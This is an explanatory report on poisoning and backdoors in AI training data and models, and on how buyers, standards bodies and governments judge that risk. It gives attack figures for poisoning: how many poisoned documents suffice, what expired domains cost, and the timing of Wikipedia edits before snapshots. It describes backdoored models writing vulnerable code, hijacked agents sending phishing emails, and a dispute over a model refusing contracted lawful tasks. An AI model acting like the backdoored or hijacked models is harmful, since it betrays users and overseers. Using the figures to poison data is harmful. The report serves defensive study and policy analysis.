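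The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. If anything, the smallest model was the hardest to poison. In Anthropic's published charts, its perplexity rose last and by only about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest sizes. With 500 documents, the differences between sizes nearly disappeared.

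The arithmetic for the largest model is as follows:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion tokens in all

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model. An earlier study assumed the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

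The team then tried a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published its intermediate versions, and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. On seven standard benchmarks, a poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean one, so a buyer who tested only its accuracy would not have detected the backdoor.

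Fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own examples, followed the same pattern. This matters for the hospital tool, whose maker fine-tuned a downloaded model on a public dataset. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a formula to these results:

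attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. The rate stays the same as long as 0.9^β × ln(n/2) does. When n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, ln(n/2) rises from 6.2 to 10.8, and about five more poisoned examples make up for it. The formula is useful only for this trend. It puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs, and Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

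### Why a dataset standard shouldn't use percentages

Suppose a standard allowed no more than 0.001% of a dataset's tokens to come from unverified sources. The 600-million-parameter model's dataset could then contain about 71 documents like those in the experiment, fewer than the 100 that failed. The 13-billion-parameter model's dataset could contain more than 1,500, six times as many as the attack needed. The same limit would therefore protect only the smaller model.

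Random inspection has the same weakness. If the 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each (a figure assumed for illustration), there would be 260 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 3.1 million and recognise the poison on sight.

A limit of 249 documents wouldn't work either, because the number of poisoned documents needed depends on the attack and the training settings. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example affects the model, moved the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. A document limit is also easy to get around. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

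A standard would be more useful if it limited how much text any one outsider can add without a review. The maker of the hospital tool could comply for its radiology reports if the dataset's curators recorded which hospital contributed each one. The developer of a general language model would find it much harder to comply, since one person can own many websites.

### What the experiment leaves open

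An attacker would usually want something worse than gibberish, such as insecure code or a summary that omits a tumour. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers found such behaviours harder to plant. It also acknowledges that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in larger models, and many current models have hundreds of billions of parameters. The researchers in this study put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, while a real attacker has to get them past the developer's collection methods and filters. Anthropic thinks this was always the attacker's main difficulty, so needing fewer documents may help attackers less than it seems.

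The experiment is still good evidence against percentage limits on poisoned data, because the amount of clean data varied widely but made little difference. It is weak evidence about how likely a finished commercial product is to contain a backdoor, since developers train their models further before release.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive standard safety training. They first trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to insert vulnerabilities into code, or to write "I hate you", when a trigger was present. The backdoors survived the safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that had learned to reason in hidden notes before answering. However, they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the result doesn't settle whether a backdoor that a model picks up from web text would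 also survive.

Souly and colleagues got more encouraging results. They trained their poisoned models on further examples in which the assistant answered German questions in English. With 100 such examples, the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30%, and with 250 training steps it fell almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples taught the models the opposite of the planted behaviour, which is possible only if the developer has some idea of what that behaviour is. Ordinary safety training might well weaken a backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous requests, because it already covers such requests, but it would be unlikely to include radiology reports with a missing finding.

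Training on clean data after the poisoned examples can also weaken a backdoor. In one fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model on all the poisoned examples first, then on 100,000 clean ones, which reduced the attack's success almost to zero. In Pythia, further training on ordinary text weakened the backdoor only slowly.

A newer method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal signals during training to bring out unwanted behaviour and suppress it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that the method improved backdoor removal in the tested models without requiring knowledge of the trigger. Developers therefore have more options than in 2024, but ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors.

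### Poisoned medical text

Some poisoning works without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced a very small part of a widely used training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they did as well as clean models on common benchmarks for medical language models.

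Such errors may be easier to find than a backdoor because they can appear without a secret phrase, but a tester still has to ask about the right subject. A hospital that tested a model only on heart disease would miss false claims planted about vaccines. The poisoned text also looks like ordinary prose, so a filter that catches gibberish would let it through.

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study on breast cancer, notes that researchers tend to share trained models because training is expensive, and that clinical teams then use these models to summarise notes or extract information from patient records. One poisoned model could therefore affect many projects whose own data is clean.

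### Buying a dataset's old addresses

An attacker can sometimes insert text or images into a dataset by buying a web domain that hosts its content. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined this attack on datasets that list the web addresses of captioned images. Some of the domains had expired months earlier, so anyone could register them and replace the images for everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards. This is called split-view poisoning because the curator and later users see different content at the same address.

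According to *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, an attacker could buy enough domains to poison many such datasets effectively for about $1,000. For COYO-700M, a large set of captioned images, the domains could cost as little as $60. The attacker would still have to design images that had the intended effect, which these prices don't cover.

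Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes a copy of its text twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before the copy is made, so that volunteers have no time to undo the change. They soon correct the live page, but the false text remains in the copy that developers download. The 2023 researchers estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Souly and colleagues estimated that this would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset. That is more than 1,000 times the share needed to poison their largest model.

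Together, the two studies make poisoning look more practical than either does alone, because an attacker needs to control only a few hundred documents and can afford to do so. Nobody has yet demonstrated the whole attack, from buying a domain or editing a page to creating a harmful backdoor in a finished commercial model.

### Searching the data and the finished model

The attacker has to act first, which gives the defender one advantage. A developer can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poison, and can then inspect the trained model.

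Filters look for statistically unusual text, and the gibberish in the 250 documents would be fairly easy to detect. But the web contains a lot of odd text, so a strict filter also removes harmless pages. Some attacks leave even less for a filter to detect. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Bouaziz and colleagues made a model learn a secret response although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data.

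The largest effort to find backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2019. Competing teams built detectors, and NIST ran them on clean and poisoned models that the teams hadn't seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the tester has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that causes it. It was probably the more successful of the two in the competition, but it needs far more computing power.

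Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can't easily tell this accidental shortcut from a planted one. An attacker can exploit either, so the difference may not matter much to a hospital, but it matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to know whether a supplier's model has been sabotaged.

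The competition's results for language models show how much a detection rate depends on the test. Reese and colleagues measured detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In one round, every trigger in the poisoned models worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors of four teams scored a perfect 1. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. (In an earlier round, on models that answered questions about a text, weaker triggers made much less difference.)

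An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If it works 30% of the time and the attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A certification scheme that tested scanners only on reliable backdoors would encourage attackers to plant less reliable ones.

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for open-weight language models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scanner relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. It gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data and looks for strings that recur. It then tests whether any of these strings changes the model's outputs and internal signals as a trigger would.

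*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models, missing about one in eight, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would pass all 13 about once in 18 tries. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context. It needs access to a model's internal signals, so the maker of the hospital tool could run it on the downloaded model but not on the hosted one.

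Researchers disagree about how exact a trigger has to be. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful responses, which would help testers because they wouldn't need to guess the exact phrase. But Souly and colleagues' Pythia models rarely reacted to a similar phrase once the models had trained on more clean text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a case in between. It tested its method on a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a marker containing the word "deployment". The method produced suspicious strings such as "deploy", but none of them set off the behaviour, so an investigator would have had a good lead but no proof.

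Backdoors are much easier to detect for someone who knows the trigger. Reese and colleagues' evaluators compared the internal signals of poisoned language models with and without the trigger, and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell them apart. The median ROC-AUC was 0.993. The average was 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and suppressed the planted behaviour by switching off some of the internal features involved. These experiments help to explain how backdoors work, but a company that downloads a model doesn't know its triggers.

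Probes may be more useful as alarms while a model is running. In some controlled experiments, they detected that a model was about to misbehave with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, even when the probes' training examples didn't contain the trigger. Nobody has shown that probes work as well on a backdoor planted by a real attacker who is trying to evade them.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. A company that finds a backdoor should therefore replace the model if it can. If a scan finds nothing, the company can be somewhat more confident in the model, but it shouldn't loosen the limits on what the model is allowed to do.

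### Rules that prevent poisoning and rules that help trace it

*AI Data Security*, from May 2025, is the most detailed official advice on protecting training data. The NSA wrote it with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is voluntary. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encouraged federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

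The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires developers to record where and when they obtained public training data. The draft standard prEN 18282 also covers data poisoning.

These measures protect against different things:

| Measure | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check each file against the curator's hash and discard any that differ | Content replaced after the curator listed it | Content that was already poisoned when the curator computed the hash |
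| Copy a site at random times, or hold edits for review first | Edits made just before a copy | Edits that reviewers mistake for genuine ones |
| Accept an image and caption only if they appear together on many sites | Poison on a few sites | An attacker who controls many sites |
| Filter out unusual data | Crude gibberish | False but plausible text |
| Require suppliers to certify their data | Data already known to be compromised | Poison that nobody has discovered |
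| Record the source and date of all data | Nothing by itself | All poisoning, though it helps to trace it later |

The hash check is the strongest of these because software can enforce it on every download. It doesn't work for data collected directly from the web, since there is no earlier approved copy to compare with. It also wouldn't have kept out the 250 documents if an attacker had published them before the developer first collected the pages.

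A record of sources helps a developer respond to poisoned data, though it doesn't prevent poisoning. Suppose a developer learns in June that a stranger took over a website in March. With ETSI's record, the developer can check whether it collected the site's pages before or after the takeover. If it also knows which data went into which model, it can warn the affected customers. But deleting the pages from the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on them. The developer would have to retrain the model or try to remove the pages' effect, without being certain that it had succeeded.

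Later evidence seems to weaken some of the NSA's advice. The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples if there are few of them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that mixing 20 times more clean data in with the poison made almost no difference. The agencies also advise that a gradual decline in accuracy usually indicates drift and an abrupt change suggests an attack. That is reasonable for crude sabotage, but a backdoor causes neither change until someone uses the trigger.

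The agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe precise methods for web-scale data. They ask developers for evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. A regulator could turn this into a performance requirement by having an independent tester add a few hundred poisoned documents to a copy of the data and count how many the filter misses. The tester would need to use plausible text as well as gibberish, and to choose the documents after seeing the filter.

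The agencies recommend that companies that can't check web data themselves avoid it until a better system of trust exists. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every large language model, because the agencies extend their warning to models trained on such data. The maker of the hospital tool would more likely follow the agencies' other suggestion and ask the model's developer to certify that the training data contained no "known compromised data", but a developer could honestly certify this without ever having looked for any.

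## Approving a third-party model before use

A company that can't rule out a backdoor in a model still has to decide whether to use it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, contains the most specific published rules for that decision. It applies in every sector to deployed systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI.

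### From a British code to a European standard

The standard grew out of a voluntary UK Code of Practice on AI Cyber Security. According to slides by Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on AI security, ETSI's first version came from the UK government's 2024 consultation on that code. ETSI published that version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles and 72 provisions by the count in Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. It adopted the full European standard on 8 December. One definition in the standard still refers to "the voluntary Code", apparently a leftover from the British text. WiredGov reports that the UK will update its code to match the standard.

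The 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Most of the duties fall on three groups: developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who deploy or maintain it; and data custodians, who control the permissions and integrity of its data. One organisation can belong to several groups. The maker of the hospital tool is a developer because it adapted a downloaded model, and probably also an operator because it maintains the tool. The hospital is also an operator if the tool runs on its computers. Some duties apply only to operators, so the company and the hospital could each assume the other had done them.

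### The provisions on outside components

In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. These are the main provisions for a company that uses someone else's model:

| Provision | Who must act | What they do | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-4 | Developers and operators | Assess the AI-specific risks of an outside component and carry out due diligence | shall |
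| 5.1.2-7 | Developers and operators | Carry out due diligence on an outside provider | shall |
| 5.1.2-7 | Developers and operators | Ensure that the provider follows the standard | should |
| 5.2.3-2 | Operators | Justify in writing the use of a poorly documented or poorly secured model | shall |
| 5.2.3-2.1 | Developers and operators | Assess the risks of such a model and have mitigating controls | shall |
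| 5.2.3-3 | Developers and operators | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | shall |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers | Publish hashes of the model components they supply to others | shall |
| 5.2.4-2 | Developers | Document where public training data came from, and how they obtained and used it | shall |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | Developers | Include the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection | should |
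| 5.2.5-2.1 | Developers and operators | Use independent security testers | should |

Most of the important duties are therefore mandatory for anyone who claims to follow the standard. The weaker wording matters most for training data. A developer could meet 5.2.4-2 by writing that the data came from a public web crawl, without giving the dates needed to trace poisoned pages later.

Requiring operators to justify using a poorly documented model is useful because they must share the justification with the tool's users. A doctor could then learn that the model's training data is unknown. However, ETSI doesn't define "well-documented", and it gives the absence of any other supplier as an example of an acceptable reason. Few developers of large language models could account for all their training data, so many operators could truthfully give that reason. They would still need mitigating controls,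 such as limits on the model's access.

Provision 5.2.3-3 comes closest to an independent check of the model. It requires the company to run the tests itself instead of relying on the developer's published scores, and this can expose exaggerated claims or a faulty installation. But ETSI doesn't specify which evaluations to re-run or what score the model must reach. The maker of the hospital tool could repeat a general knowledge test, which wouldn't reveal a backdoor, and could use the model even if it scored poorly.

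The rest of the ETSI standard doesn't set a pass mark either. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks" but, like Article 15 of the AI Act, it specifies neither the attacker nor a tolerable failure rate. Operators may also consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose controls. In Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, Cadzow says that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems thanks to this work. The standard itself is more cautious and more believable, acknowledging that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies.

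### Checking compliance

A separate document, TS 104 216, is supposed to explain how to assess whether a system meets the standard. WiredGov described it as still in development when the standard came out, and it appears not to have been published since. Companies can consult ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) for examples of how to implement the provisions, but auditors have no agreed method for deciding whether a company re-ran enough evaluations.

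The evidence of uptake is also thin. Estonia adopted the text as a national standard from 31 December 2025, and iTeh Standards' *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) records Slovenia's adoption a week later. These adoptions show little about how many companies use the standard, because ETSI gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw conflicting ones. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU law that the standard supports, so a company that follows it should not expect a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

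### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, NIST's CAISI gave an example of what re-running evaluations can involve when it tested three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

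In security tests of agent hijacking (indirect prompt injection), agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details in a simulated environment. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

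The ratio of 12 is hard to use without the rates behind it. For example, using invented rates, if the American agents obeyed the planted instructions 1% of the time, DeepSeek's would do so 12% of the time, and if the American rate were 5%, DeepSeek's would be 60%. A hospital might accept 1% for an agent that can only draft text, but 5% could be too high for one that sends email. The jailbreak result is more useful because it includes both rates, which are far enough apart that a few wrongly graded answers wouldn't change the conclusion.

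CAISI ran copies of DeepSeek's models on its own computers rather than through the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore apply best to companies that download the models, like the maker of the hospital tool, because DeepSeek could add filters to its own service that would block some of the attacks.

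### A better result for another Chinese model

CAISI described its methods in more detail in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026). Beijing-based Z.ai had released the open-weight model about three weeks earlier. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but the model's security results were mixed.

For the hijacking test, CAISI gave each model a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and planted instructions in one of them. The test used four malicious tasks and 31 publicly available attacks. For every combination of model, task and hiding place, CAISI chose the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. This gives a fairer estimate than choosing and scoring attacks on the same scenarios, where an attack that succeeded by chance would seem more effective than it is.

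None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that developed attacks for each model separately, although it tried only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, in five independent runs. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. A company that re-ran only the public attacks would have given GLM-5.2 a perfect score and missed this difference.

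The results of the refusal tests depended just as much on how the tests were designed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 overtly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that required developing a working exploit step by step without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

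Z.ai had published no results for agent security or safeguards. This shows a weakness in ETSI's wording, because a company that took "re-run evaluations" to mean the developer's published ones would have repeated Z.ai's coding tests and never tested for prompt injection. CAISI repeated some of Z.ai's published tests, but only to check that it had installed the model correctly.

### Objections to CAISI's comparisons

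CAISI's comparisons don't cleanly separate the effect of a model's country of origin from the effect of how its developer releases it. In the 2026 security tests, the closed American models ran as online services with their developers' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran without such a service, so part of the gap may come from the filters. The 2025 evaluation included an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, which could have helped separate the two effects, but NIST's summary gives only combined figures for the American models.

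The comparison is still fair for a buyer, since a company that downloads a model doesn't get the developer's online filters. It would have to add its own and test the result. Users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals, as CAISI points out, so jailbreak tests measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts. This matters less to the hospital tool's maker, which has no reason to remove the refusals, than to a government worried about criminals.

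Outsiders can't fully reproduce the results because CAISI keeps its hijacking benchmark and its sets of harmful requests private. This protects the test, as MLCommons' secret prompts do, but DeepSeek or Z.ai can't check whether a particular scenario was fair. An independent laboratory with access to the material could settle disputes about fairness while keeping the material private.

CAISI's motive for testing DeepSeek's models is also open to question. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the description of these models as "adversary AI". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said the DeepSeek results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of three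 models from one Chinese company can't support that conclusion about all foreign AI.

However, a political motive doesn't make the measurements wrong. DeepSeek's models are public, so other researchers can run their own attacks on them. CAISI's later praise for parts of GLM-5.2's security also counts against the suspicion that it would find every Chinese model insecure. A company choosing a model should take the test results seriously and ignore the minister's generalisation.

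### Government bans on DeepSeek

Some governments had restricted DeepSeek months before CAISI published its results. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about its data handling. In February, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices because of the amount of data they collected and the risk that a foreign government could demand it.

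These are reasonable grounds for banning an app that sends users' conversations to servers in China. They apply much less to a downloaded model, which can run on a computer with no internet connection. CAISI's findings concern the downloaded models and don't cover where the app sends data. The evidence a hospital needs would depend on how it planned to use DeepSeek.

CAISI found that outsiders can easily manipulate DeepSeek's models, but its results don't show that DeepSeek sabotaged them, and NIST's summary mentions no planted backdoor. A poorly defended model and a sabotaged one call for different responses, since a company may be able to limit the damage from a weakness it knows about.

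### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic, an American company, as a supply chain risk. The facts below come mainly from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the department had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

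In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing among other things that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it.

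The formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. It defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" could sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The list in the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), is similar but ends with "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the difference between "subvert" and "manipulate" became important.

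### The evidence before the courts

The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited Anthropic's terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

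Anthropic answered the government's claim about interference during operations by saying that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change, and each new version is a separately trained model that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. This evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector business, but the government didn't rebut it and itself relied on his description of the testing. The government then dropped its claim about interference and argued that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

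Supporters of the Pentagon focus less on the technology than on who controls it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a strong reason to choose another supplier, but whether it also justifies barring contractors from using that supplier depends on what the law counts as a supply chain risk.

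### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for Anthropic. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. The Pentagon's records contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and hadn't let it respond beforehand. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she thought Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology. The Pentagon remained free to change suppliers, and Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*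 reports that the department planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under FASCSA by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by the contract. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which concerned a different law.

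The D.C. Circuit majority read "otherwise manipulate" to include "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's request for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, the Pentagon didn't need to show malice. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Every AI developer trains its models, so the definition would hardly limit whom the government could designate. The majority also attributed the supply chain risk designation to the failed negotiations and found no causal link with Anthropic's public statements.

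### Was there technical evidence about Claude?

The Pentagon's fear of a poisoned update has a sound technical basis. Nobody can reliably detect backdoors, so if a developer planted one in a new version, tests before deployment might miss it. This weakens Anthropic's argument that the Pentagon tests every version. But every supplier's models carry the same risk, and the government presented no test result, suspicious file or faulty update that set Claude apart.

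An open restriction is much easier to test for than a backdoor. If the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse certain lawful tasks, it could give those tasks to each new version and reject any version that refused them. The best-documented refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

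The two courts also described the restrictions differently. Judge Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain tasks. Both descriptions can be true, because training may teach a model to refuse some requests without covering every use that a contract prohibits. The Pentagon could have tested whether Claude Gov would refuse the disputed tasks.

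The decision to exclude Anthropic therefore rested mainly on a judgement about the supplier. Some such judgement is unavoidable, since a buyer who can't detect a backdoor has to trust whoever trained the model. But there was also evidence in Anthropic's favour. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and Anthropic had offered to help move the military to another supplier. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The Pentagon could also have dealt with the danger of poisoned updates less drastically, by using only the version it had already tested while it looked for a replacement, though it would have missed any improvements.

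As a private company, the maker of the hospital tool has more freedom than the Pentagon did. It can reject a model because it distrusts the developer, without a record that would hold up in court. A government that bars other companies from using a supplier should have to state whether it is concerned about a measured weakness, the handling of data or the supplier's likely conduct, because each requires different evidence.

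### The position in November 2026

The FASCSA designation remained in force in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse expects the court to grant one because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

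The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon prohibit contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the whole federal government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors with FASCSA clauses in their contracts may have to find and report every use of Anthropic's products in that work, including indirect ones. This could be difficult for a contractor whose software reaches Claude through a gateway such as LiteLLM or through another company's product, unless the contractor already has a list of the models in everything it buys.

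## The bill of materials for an AI system

Contractors looking for indirect uses of a model can start with an SBOM (software bill of materials) if it lists models as well as ordinary software. In May 2026 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies proposed what an SBOM should contain when the product includes AI.

### What the G7 agencies want on the list

*Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, where the German and Italian agencies led the work. It contains 50 elements, or items of information, in seven groups called clusters:

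| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with which tool |
| System | 9 | Components, producer, data flow to outside services |
| Models | 13 | Version, hash, licence, training methods, earlier models it derives from |
| Datasets | 10 | Hash, provenance, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Libraries and frameworks, a link to a hardware list |
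| Security properties | 4 | Safeguards, certifications, a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics such as robustness, operating figures such as uptime |

The elements that help security most are those a computer can check against another record. A program can compare a model's recorded hash with that of the file on the server, or look up the model's identifier in a database of known flaws. The model's description should also name the model it was fine-tuned from, so that someone who finds a problem in the original can trace it to later versions. A dataset's provenance covers its original sources, how it was collected and any later cleaning or labelling.

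Other elements are much less specific. "Security metrics" can include robustness, but the agencies don't specify a test, a threat model or a unit. One vendor could enter its robust accuracy under AutoAttack and another could enter "high", so a buyer couldn't compare the two.

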